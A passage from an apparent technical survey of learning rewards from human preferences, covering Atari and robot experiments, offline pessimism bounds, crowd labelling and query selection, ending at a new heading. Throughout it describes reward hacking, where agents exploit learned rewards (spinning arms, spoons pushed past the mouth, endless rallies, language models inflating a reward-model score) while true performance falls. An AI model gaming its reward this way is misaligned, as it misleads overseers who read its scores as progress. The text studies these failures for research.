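A toy version of Pong shows how such a reward can arise from correct labels. Suppose a won point is worth 1 and a lost point −1. An untrained paddle misses almost every ball, so the early clips contain only lost points and uneventful play. Annotators prefer the uneventful clips, and the reward model learns to give −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else it has seen. No label covers a won point, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Suppose it gives 0 there too.

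Three policies, compared over the same playing time, would then get these totals:

| Policy | Points won | Points lost | True total | Learned total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0 | 21 | −21 | −21 |
| Rallies forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays to win | 21 | 5 | 16 | −5 |

The learned reward is exactly right about the first two policies. As the agent improves from −21 towards 0, its true score and learned reward rise together, so neither reveals a problem. But an agent that plays to win has to take risks, and the learned reward counts only the points it loses by taking them. Rallying forever therefore gets the highest total learned reward, even though playing to win has a true score 16 points higher.

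Suppose an annotator compares a clip of a won point with an uneventful clip and prefers the won point. The reward model had given both clips 0, so it predicted a 50% chance of this answer. Training on the answer raises the learned value of a won point to $w$, and the total for playing to win becomes $21w - 5$. This total is positive once $w$ exceeds $5/21$, or about 0.24. At that value, the reward model still predicts only a 56% chance that the annotator will prefer the won point. One label can therefore reverse the order of the two policies long before the reward model has learned a point's true value.

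One new label among thousands may barely change a real network's output, and the change has to carry over to similar frames. The labelers also have to see the agent win a point. Once the agent has settled into perfect rallies, its clips no longer show won points, so new labels on those clips can't supply the missing information. Labels are more useful while the agent is still erratic enough to win a point by accident.

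### A finished reward model and a new agent

Ibarz and colleagues started from a much better position, with nine Atari games and 6,800 labels per run, mostly from a simulated annotator. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. This should make the task easier, because the original agent had to learn from a reward that was poor at first and kept changing, while the new one had the finished version from its first step.

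The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During training on these three games, the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to earn learned reward that lowered its game score. This is reward hacking, and anyone who saw only the learned reward would have thought the agent was improving.

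Labeling continued until the original agent reached its best performance, so the toy Pong, where labels stopped at beginners' play, doesn't explain this result. But the 6,800 pairs of clips cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the original agent's experience, and show only situations that agent reached. A new agent that explores differently can reach situations for which the reward model has no labels.

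Ibarz and colleagues also found that the learned reward generally matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. The reward model often predicted roughly how much reward a stretch of play deserved but not exactly when it was due, and an agent can exploit such timing errors.

Suppose a key is worth 1 point, and the reward model spreads this point over the five steps before the agent picks up the key and the five steps after, at 0.1 per step. The rewards in any clip that contains the whole event still add up to 1, so the model predicts the annotator's answers correctly. But an agent that walks up to the key and turns back gets 0.5 each time, and it can repeat this forever. After three approaches, it has earned more than it would have by picking up the key.

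An annotator comparing this trick with a clip in which nothing happens would call it a tie, but the reward model would give the trick a 62% chance of winning. Training on the tie would lower the reward for walking up to the key without taking it. Ibarz and colleagues compare such corrections during online training to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it.

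How quickly annotators catch a trick depends on how many clips they see. Late in training, the schedule in these experiments provided about five labels per 100,000 steps, covering ten randomly chosen clips. If a trick takes up 1% of the agent's play, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten shows it. At 30% of play, the chance is 97%. Online labels therefore don't prevent reward hacking from starting. Even in online training, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when they added errors to the labels. They found persistent reward hacking only when the labels had stopped.

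### What the Atari experiments leave open

In the 2018 experiment, the researchers both froze the reward model and replaced the agent. They did not continue training the original agent on the frozen reward, or train a new agent on the finished reward while adding fresh labels. Either test would help separate the effect of stopping the labels from the effect of starting with a new agent.

The three failures also came in the games the researchers had chosen because they are hard to explore. In two of them, rewards are so rare that many comparisons end in ties. The paper reports no comparable collapse in the other six games, so a frozen reward may be much safer for a game like Pong, where points come often, than for a game with rare rewards.

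The published training curves show a single run for each of the three games. The reward models were small by current standards, with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each and one layer of 64 units. A larger network might extrapolate better, but it might also overfit a few thousand labels more.

The 2017 test has a different weakness. Clips of an untrained agent are poor training data for any reward model, so the result might only show that people should label better recordings. A test on a fixed collection that includes expert play would avoid this problem.

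### Accurate predictions and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used such a collection. They trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded it acting at random for a share of its steps, from none to all, which gave them 324 recordings. A program compared every pair, 52,326 in total, and always labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

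The experiments used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. The reward models predicted the preferences in a separate test set very well, but the policies trained on them were poor.

| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
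| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies did maximise the learned reward, so the learning algorithm did not cause their poor behaviour. In the reaching task, the total learned reward was 45.0 for the policy trained on it and only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues call this combination of accurate predictions and poor behaviour reward misidentification.

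The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recordings, rotation speed was weakly correlated with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions on the recordings, but the new policy could spin much faster than anything in them, so the small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction rather than reducing its distance to the mouth, so the reward kept increasing as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

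Such failures can occur even when the reward model's average error is small. Suppose spinning occurs in one of every 10,000 recorded steps, and the reward model overestimates its reward by 10. This adds only 0.001 to the average error per step, but a policy that always spins collects the extra 10 on every step. A test set drawn from the recordings measures the average error, so it can miss the large overestimates that reinforcement learning searches for.

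An agent can also play well when its reward model fits the labels poorly. Of the nine Atari games, Enduro seemed to have the worst-fitting reward model, with a loss more than four times the lowest achievable value. The game awards points continuously for speed, and the simulated annotator preferred one clip to another even when they differed by a single point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well. So test accuracy alone is a poor basis for deciding that a reward model needs no more labels.

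### Would more labels or a larger network have helped?

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 780 and 7,140 comparisons. In the feeding task, success rose from 5.7% to 43.7% with 780 comparisons and to 60.3% with 7,140. In the reaching task, 67 times as many comparisons raised success only from 4% to 10%, and the true total reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. More labels on the same kind of recordings can help, but they may also make the reward model more confident about a pattern that holds only in those recordings.

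Their tests of larger networks are relevant to the objection that the Atari reward models were too small. The researchers used a measure called EPIC to compare each learned reward with the true reward, where a smaller distance means that the two are more alike. On the recorded situations, the distance was 0.210 for a larger network and 0.233 for a smaller one. On the situations that the agents reached during reinforcement learning, both rewards were much less accurate, and the larger network's was worse, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. The networks in this comparison had at most three layers of 256 units, so the result is only weak evidence about very large models.

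A simulated annotator chose the better recording with a probability that depended on how much better it was. Fewer than 3% of its answers were wrong, but the resulting policies performed far worse than those trained on perfect answers. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy also led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. For crowd labelling, this means that a low error rate on held-out answers doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless.

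Misidentification did not occur in every task. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run forward, and the reward depends essentially on its speed in that direction. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the policies that scored well on the learned reward matched those that scored well on the true one fairly well. The policies trained on the learned reward still fell short, but Tien and colleagues attribute this mainly to reinforcement learning failing to maximise a reasonably good reward. A frozen reward is more likely to work when the goal is this simple and the network can observe the quantity that determines the true reward.

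### A reward that works for only one agent

Researchers usually judge a reward model by the performance of the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this can hide a serious defect, which they call a relearning failure. A reward that produced a good policy the first time may fail to train a new one from scratch. In experiments with small discrete worlds and simulated control tasks, the severity of this failure could depend on the design of the reward model and on the mix of behaviour in its data.

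The online loop is one possible cause of this. The 2017 system kept only its latest labels, so its reward model could forget what it had learned from the agent's early play, which is where a new agent starts. If the reward model no longer penalizes standing in a corner, the original agent may be unaffected, but a new one may never leave the corner. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their labels, so this kind of forgetting is a less likely cause of the failures in their experiment.

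A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which a learned reward gave significantly different values from the true one after the researchers added a second goal. Policies trained on either reward still earned almost the same amount. In another version of the world, which had an object that destroys the goal, the same learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing. This reward model learned from numerical rewards, but good behaviour in one environment doesn't show that a reward learned from comparisons is right either.

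More recent results on frozen rewards are mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested for relearning failures by training new policies on rewards already corrected with preferences. The new policies stayed near-optimal in three environments. In a fourth, blood glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps. Longer training gives the agent more chances to find an error in the reward.

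*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that a frozen reward model was enough in tasks where it already captured the true reward, but led to reward hacking and collapse where it did not. Updating the reward model does not always help, however. The reward model in that paper learns from a reward signal that the agent can exploit, so if it kept updating, it would learn to reward the exploit. New preference labels can correct a reward model only because they come from someone who judges the behaviour independently of the learned reward.

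Both of these newer works start from a reward that somebody had already specified, and neither repeats the Atari experiments. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that continuing to train language models on a preference reward model raised the score from that reward model, while results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

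### When fresh labels are not enough

Tien and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence against a simple case for online labels. In a preliminary test, they started with a reward model and policy trained on their recordings, then added labels in 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the original recordings, and trained the reward model and policy further. Each round therefore added 45 comparisons among the new trajectories, plus ten for every original recording. After the 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences very accurately and the policy still performed poorly.

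This doesn't fit well with the idea that the reward model will correct a trick once annotators have seen it. One possible explanation is that each correction moved the policy to another error. Another is that both networks continued from their earlier versions, so they may have kept errors that training from scratch would have avoided. The test also compared whole trajectories, which give less information about the moment of failure than short clips do. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Its result shows that online collection can fail, but doesn't establish how often this happens.

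Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method had more success with repeated rounds. A person first writes an imperfect reward. For example, rewarding high average speed in traffic encourages blocking the on-ramps. The system trains a policy on this reward, compares the policy's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the written reward. It then trains a policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

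When the written reward puts a pair of trajectories in the wrong order, a correction can either raise the reward of the better one or lower that of the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that is rewarded too much. It also discourages changes to the reward on pairs that were already in the right order. On reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer preferences to reach good performance than methods that learned the whole reward from preferences. This supports labelling what the current policy does, though the method also had the advantage of starting from a written reward. The preferences in these experiments also came from a program.

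Corrections from human annotators can push the learned reward in the wrong direction. When Ibarz and colleagues used people's answers in Pong, the annotators prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball, because the restart gave the agent an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. These labels arrived throughout training and covered the agent's current behaviour.

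## How far can a fixed set of preferences go?

When people rewarded the Pong agent for hitting the ball instead of scoring, their answers went into a reward model that the agent was already training on. If all the labels are collected before training starts, researchers can review them, discard those that don't reflect the goal of the task, and keep a record of what the agent learned from. Nobody has to be available to label while the agent trains.

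A fixed set of labels also makes comparisons between algorithms repeatable. In online training, each algorithm produces its own clips and gets its own labels, so one algorithm may do better only because its annotators were more careful. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uni-RLHF* that the number of annotators and the details of the set-up can change final performance considerably. They published labelled datasets for 30 tasks so that other researchers could start from the same labels.

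For some robots, the main reason to use a fixed set of preferences is safety. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to move among pedestrians, where learning by trial and error means running into people. In its simulated recordings, 23.6% of runs ended in a collision. It also avoids the cost of annotators by having a program compare the clips. The program chooses the clip without a collision or, if both or neither has one, the clip in which the robot got further towards its goal. The results are therefore not evidence about human labels.

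### Coverage and pessimism

A dataset covers a policy if its labelled comparisons include the kinds of situations and actions that the policy would produce. It only needs to cover what a good policy would do, not everything an agent could do.

Many reward functions fit the same preference labels almost equally well. A pessimistic method handles this ambiguity by scoring each policy by the lowest total reward that any of these functions gives it, then picking the policy with the highest score.

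Suppose annotators compare two ordinary Pong shots a thousand times, but compare a rare trick shot with one of them only once. The trick shot's true reward is 1.0 lower, so under the Bradley-Terry model there is a 27% chance that the single answer favours it. If it does, the best-fitting reward model gives the trick shot the highest reward allowed, and the agent plays it all the time. Another thousand comparisons of the ordinary shots would not correct this. Under pessimism, the agent instead uses the lowest plausible reward for each shot, which is far below the highest for the trick shot because a single answer leaves a wide range of possible rewards.

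In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that in one problem with only four actions, the plain method of maximizing the best-fitting reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons people make. With $n$ comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

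Pessimism can't make up for missing coverage, though. In the earlier toy Pong, the labels showed that a lost point was worth −1 and uneventful play 0, but no clip contained a won point. If a won point could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the policy that wins 21 points and loses 5 could total as little as −26, so a pessimistic agent also rallies forever, for a total of 0. If the archive had enough labelled clips of won points to place their value between 0.6 and 1, the lowest total would be 7.6, and the agent would play to win.

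### A guarantee and its conditions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a theorem. Their method first collects every reward function whose fit to the labels is within a set margin of the best fit. Call this set $\mathcal R$. It then chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\left[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\right]$$

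where $J(\pi;r)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\mu$ is a reference, usually the recorded behaviour itself. The subtraction cancels the reward's offset, which comparisons can't determine.

For any target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true shortfall is then at most

$$J(\pi^{\dagger};r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

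Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $\mathcal N$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent, and $c$ is a constant. Halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many labels.

Each candidate reward has an average error in judging how much better the target policy is than the reference, and a root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across all candidate rewards, or zero if no ratio is positive. In the Pong archive without winners, a reward that undervalues won points makes no error on any labelled pair, so $C$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound. If 1% of the pairs differed by a won point, $C$ would be finite. Raising that share to 4% would roughly halve $C$ and cut the number of labels needed to a quarter.

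If the target is the recorded behaviour itself, $C$ is zero, so the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good as whatever produced the recordings. This is useful for anyone who already has a robot that works acceptably and wants to improve it without experiments.

The factor $\kappa$ can be very large. For the logistic function it equals $2+e^{R}+e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can have. It is about 9.5 when $R=2$ and about 22,000 when $R=10$. It grows because people almost always choose a trajectory that is far better, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is. The theorem therefore doesn't help much in planning a label budget. It also assumes that annotators err exactly as the formula predicts, that the model can represent the true reward, and that the environment's responses are known. A second theorem drops the last assumption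 and adds an error term for learning those responses.

Coverage of whole trajectories is a strict requirement. If a good policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded behaviour does, it is $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times more likely to produce one of its own 25-step sequences. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is not enough in general when people compare whole trajectories. In the worst case, no method gets close to the best policy with any number of labels, even if the true reward is a simple sum over steps. But $C$ can be much smaller if the set of possible rewards is restricted, for example to linear functions of a few known features.

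Finding the policy with the best worst case is also computationally hard. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) avoids building the set of rewards explicitly by treating the problem as a game between the policy and a model. The method still has a proven bound on the number of labels it needs, and it performs about as well as the leading alternatives on simulated control tasks.

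### New queries about old recordings

With a good archive of recorded behaviour, a few well-chosen labels can be enough to train a useful policy. Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL, collects new preference labels on such recordings. Like the 2017 system, it selects pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ, but it takes those pairs from the archive. The learned reward model then scores every recorded step, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the scored data.

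Before testing it, they checked whether the usual benchmark tasks needed a reward. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or a constant, then trained policies on them. On one set of Hopper recordings, training with the constant reward scored 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so when that behaviour is good, an agent can do well by copying it. In a maze where the recordings wandered between random points, the constant reward scored 57, compared with 104 for the true reward.

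Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks where a meaningless reward clearly hurt performance and used a simulated annotator. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, OPRL scored 93.5 in the simpler maze and 86.4 in the harder one, compared with 78.2 and 71.6 for randomly chosen pairs. Shin and colleagues write that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but in their results for directing traffic, random choice scored 110.1 and choosing by disagreement scored 89.0. Each score is an average of only three runs.

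Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot with six people. In the harder maze, the best version of OPRL scored 122.6 with human answers, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling the six people's labels worked better than using most individuals' labels alone. They suspect this is because each person answered only 100 queries, which left the method few pairs to choose from.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, object that disagreement about the reward can waste queries on behaviour that no good policy would show. Their method trains a value network for each reward model and looks for the pair of clips that maximises

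$$\left|\,[V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)]-[V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)]\,\right|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value networks. If they value the first clip at 8 and 3, and the second at 4 and 6, the result is 7, and an answer will favour one network over the other. If the first network is higher by 5 on both clips, the result is 0, since both networks predict the same preference.

OPRIDE also includes a simple form of pessimism. Where the value networks disagree most, it lowers the discount on future reward, typically to between 0.7 and 0.8. With an ordinary discount of 0.99, a predicted future worth 10 adds 9.9 to the value of the current step. At 0.75 it adds only 7.5. (This is pessimistic as long as the predicted future is positive. Shrinking a negative value would make it look better.)

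With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for IDRL, an earlier method that also chooses informative queries. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, OPRL 27.1 and IDRL 52.8. The choice of queries made a large difference on some tasks. On the task of sweeping an object, the lower discount scored 28.7 with random queries and 18.2 with queries chosen by disagreement, while the full method scored 78.5.

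Yang and colleagues repeated the check with meaningless rewards. An agent trained on zero rewards scored 57.5 at pushing an object, almost the same as OPRIDE's 59.1, so pushing is a poor test of the learned reward. Training on zero rewards gave a score of only 29.0 at sweeping.

Their theoretical bound separates what labels can fix from what they can't. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

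$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}$$

where $N$ is now the size of the archive, $K$ is the number of queries, and $C^{\dagger}$ is large when the archive covers good behaviour poorly. More answers shrink only the second term. Once it is small, the remaining error comes from the recordings.

### Labels from about a hundred people

Yuan and colleagues ran the largest test with human labels. They hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none with a background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each annotator received a task description and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in clips with expert labels, discarded work below an accuracy threshold, and rewrote the instructions when they noticed common misunderstandings.

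They tested this procedure on a left turn in a driving simulator. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy significantly, and agreement with the expert labels eventually reached 98%. But the filter selects for agreement with the experts, who were the researchers. The 98% figure shows that the crowd learned to apply the researchers' standard, and a careful annotator with a different idea of good driving might not have passed the filter.

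They then trained reward models on the labels, used those models to score the recorded behaviour, and trained policies offline. For comparison, they trained policies on hand-written rewards and on labels from a simulated annotator.

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and running (average of 9) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes (average of 6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
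| Robot hand (average of 9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (average success rate over 3) | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |

The first three rows use one offline algorithm, IQL, and the simpler of two reward models. Yuan and colleagues call the crowd results competitive, which is fair for most rows but not for Breakout. Switching from the hand-written reward to crowd labels lowered scores more with other algorithms. With CQL, for example, the average for the walking and running tasks fell from 78.3 to 50.1. The design of the reward model could matter even more than the source of the labels. On one set of Hopper recordings, the same crowd labels led to a score of 87.1 with a simple network and 22.7 with a transformer.

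Driving is probably the fairest comparison, because it is scored by how often the car succeeds. The walking and running tasks are scored by the hand-written reward, which favours agents trained on it. The hand-written driving reward combined eight factors, yet agents trained on crowd labels did better on the left turn, succeeding 70% of the time against 53%, and worse on the other two manoeuvres.

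On many of the same walking and running archives, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward did almost as well as the true one. They used a different offline algorithm, so the finding may not carry over exactly, but a good score on these archives is still only weak evidence that the crowd's reward was right. Yuan and colleagues' main comparison also doesn't include an agent trained on a constant reward. The drop to 22.7 is more informative because it shows that a poor reward can do harm even when the policy stays near the data.

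### A penalty for leaving the data

All these offline methods restrain the policy in some way. The 2017 agent in the "no online queries" test had no such restraint. Its algorithms could limit the size of each update, but many small updates can still take a policy far from the behaviour that people labelled. Perhaps such drift caused the agent's strange behaviour, and a penalty for leaving the data would have prevented it without any new labels.

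The usual penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy $\pi_0$. If each step is treated separately, the policy that maximises the learned reward $\hat r$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$$

so an action that the reference rarely takes needs a high learned reward to become common. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as an approximate form of pessimism, and their theorem gives a reason to use them.

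In the spinning robot example, the recordings contain one spin in 10,000 steps, and the reward model overestimates the reward for spinning by 10. If all other steps get 0, an agent without a penalty spins all the time. With $\beta=1$ it still spins on 69% of steps, because the overestimate multiplies the odds of a spin by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta=2$ the share falls to 1.5%. A strong enough penalty would therefore have stopped this kind of exploitation, although choosing $\beta$ requires some idea of how large the errors are.

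In the Pong test the reference would have been a beginner. Suppose it misses 90% of balls, returns 9% safely and hits winners off 1%, and the learned rewards are −1, 0 and 0. With $\beta=2$, the trained agent still misses about 85% of balls. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 almost eliminates the misses, but the agent still makes nine safe returns for every winner, as the beginner did. The penalty preserves that ratio because the reward model scores both shots equally. If a few labels had raised the learned reward for a winner to 1, the agent with $\beta=0.1$ would hit winners almost every time.

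The objection is right about exploitation but doesn't explain away the 2017 result. A penalty might have prevented the endless rallies, but mostly by keeping the agent a worse player. The objection is more convincing for the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues. Their labelled clips included skilled play, so an agent could have stayed near the data and still done well. Neither experiment included such a penalty, so its effect remains untested in both.

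### Behaviour outside the recordings

Chhan and colleagues cautioned that a reward learned from fixed behaviour and fixed labels may be good only for the kinds of behaviour in the dataset. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as a kind of behaviour. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of a cart with a pole attached, moving at random for 200 steps each. On average, the pole was balanced and the cart in view for 23 steps. After training on preferences for balancing, the policy achieved this for 111 steps on average. Training on preferences for swinging the pole counter-clockwise raised the average time spent swinging that way from 72 steps to 190.

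No recording showed either behaviour performed well from start to finish, but together the recordings contained all the parts needed. The pole was upright at some moments and falling at others, so annotators could compare them, and the policy then linked the good moments together. Short clips help because the recordings are more likely to contain good short sequences than good long ones. If a good policy takes each action twice as often as the recorded behaviour does, a five-step sequence is only 32 times more likely under the good policy, while a 25-step sequence is 34 million times more likely.

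The caution holds where something important hardly varies in the recordings, like the direction from which Tien and colleagues' feeding robot approached the mouth.

A reward model can also be right about behaviour more extreme than any in the data. If the true reward is proportional to running speed, and the model can represent only rewards of that form, comparisons between slow runs are enough to rank fast ones. A flexible network could instead learn a reward that rises until the highest recorded speed and then falls. Both rewards fit the archived labels equally well, so deciding between them requires an assumption about the task or a clip of the robot running faster.

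## Which pairs should the agent ask about?

An agent that trains online can produce the clip of faster running that an archive lacks, but it still has to select that clip for comparison. Annotators can judge only a tiny share of the possible pairs. A 50-million-step run of Pong contains two million 25-step segments, or about two trillion pairs, and the 2017 contractors labelled at most 5,500 of them. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person's answers provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. It therefore seems worth using some computation to find the pairs whose answers would most improve the reward model.

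### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to choose uniformly at random from the available pairs. Several other rules use the reward model's uncertainty, estimated from a set of predictors trained on the same labels. For each candidate pair, predictor $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ that the annotator will prefer the first clip.

Ensemble disagreement selects the pairs for which the preference probabilities predicted by several reward models have the highest variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used this rule to choose one in ten candidate pairs to show people.

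Predictive entropy uses only the average probability $\bar p$ and selects the pairs for which it is closest to 50%. The measure is

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p)$$

Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that each of the $M$ predictors has on its own:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

It is high when the predictors are individually confident but contradict each other.

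The agent can also ignore uncertainty and draw pairs at random from its latest episodes, so that the labels apply to the current policy's behavior.

### Two pairs with the same entropy

Suppose three predictors give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair of Pong clips, one of which shows a return with the edge of the paddle. One predictor has learned to reward such shots and another to penalise them. For a second pair, of two nearly identical rallies, all three give 0.5.

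| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.107 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.060 | 0.128 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.053 | 0.193 |

The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so the entropy rule can't tell them apart. But a label on the edge shot would teach much more. If each predictor is equally likely to be right and the annotator chooses the first clip, the probabilities that they are right become 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. After any answer about the identical rallies, they are still one third each. Information gain measures this change. The entropy over which predictor is right starts at 1.099 and falls to 0.853 after the label on the edge shot, a difference of 0.245. (These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the gain is 0.354.)

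Real systems train every predictor on the new label instead of reweighting the predictors. A label on the identical rallies would therefore still change the reward model a little, but the change would be equally likely to go in either direction.

The last two rows of the table show that disagreement and information gain can also rank pairs differently. Variance is higher for the pair with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while information gain is higher for the pair with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5. If the annotator chooses the second clip of that last pair, the predictor that gave 0.5 is 96% likely to be the right one. This assumes the annotator meant to choose that clip, though. An answer that contradicts two confident predictors is very informative if it is correct, but it could also be a slip of the finger.

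### Disagreement against random choice

In the 2017 experiments, replacing disagreement with random choice improved the results on some tasks. The researchers had described disagreement as a crude approximation to their ideal rule, which would choose each query by the expected value of the information in its answer. Ibarz and colleagues also tried disagreement on Atari games. They mention briefly that it did no better than random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose their clips at random.

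These results fit poorly with those from the offline mazes, where Shin and colleagues got clearly better policies from pairs chosen by disagreement. One possible explanation is that a few networks trained on almost the same labels poorly estimate the uncertainty that remains after labeling.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried to estimate the uncertainty better. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's weights and updates it after every answer. Even a small network with 5,000 weights would need a table of 25 million numbers to describe how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. PreferenceEKF therefore limits the uncertainty to a subspace with 200 dimensions:

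$$\theta = Az+\theta_*$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\theta_*$ for a trained starting point and $z$ for 200 unknown numbers. The fixed matrix $A$ converts changes in $z$ into changes in the weights. To find $A$, the researchers train the network on eight labelled pairs, save its weights 200 times during training, and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, then updates $z$ after each answer without reprocessing earlier answers. Drawing 100 values of $z$ gives 100 reward models for computing the information gain.

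The researchers compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks, on 12 sets of recorded robot and maze behaviour. Each method chose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted simulated answers for 3,000 other pairs throughout labelling.

Choosing pairs by information gain was significantly better, statistically, than choosing at random for three of the five methods. The difference was largest for the ensemble. For PreferenceEKF it was small enough to be due to chance, and for dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of a single network, random choice did slightly better. Choosing by disagreement or entropy did no better than random choice for either PreferenceEKF or the other leading method. So information gain seems to be the best of these rules, but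 how a reward model learned from its pairs mattered at least as much as which pairs it got.

The advantage disappeared when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues had published. None of the five methods predicted the human answers well, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which their model of a single annotator can't represent. An answer from someone with different aims would then count as evidence against reward models that were right about everybody else. The simulated annotator also followed the formula that the reward models assume, and people may not, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference was responsible. The methods chose the pairs but not the annotators who answered them.

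This is a direct warning for crowd labelling, but a limited one, because the recordings were fixed, each run had only 60 queries, and the test measured how well the reward model fitted the labels, not how an agent behaved. When the researchers trained policies on rewards from simulated labels, the policies performed similarly whichever method was used, so a better fit did not reliably produce better behaviour.

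### Asking about what the agent does now

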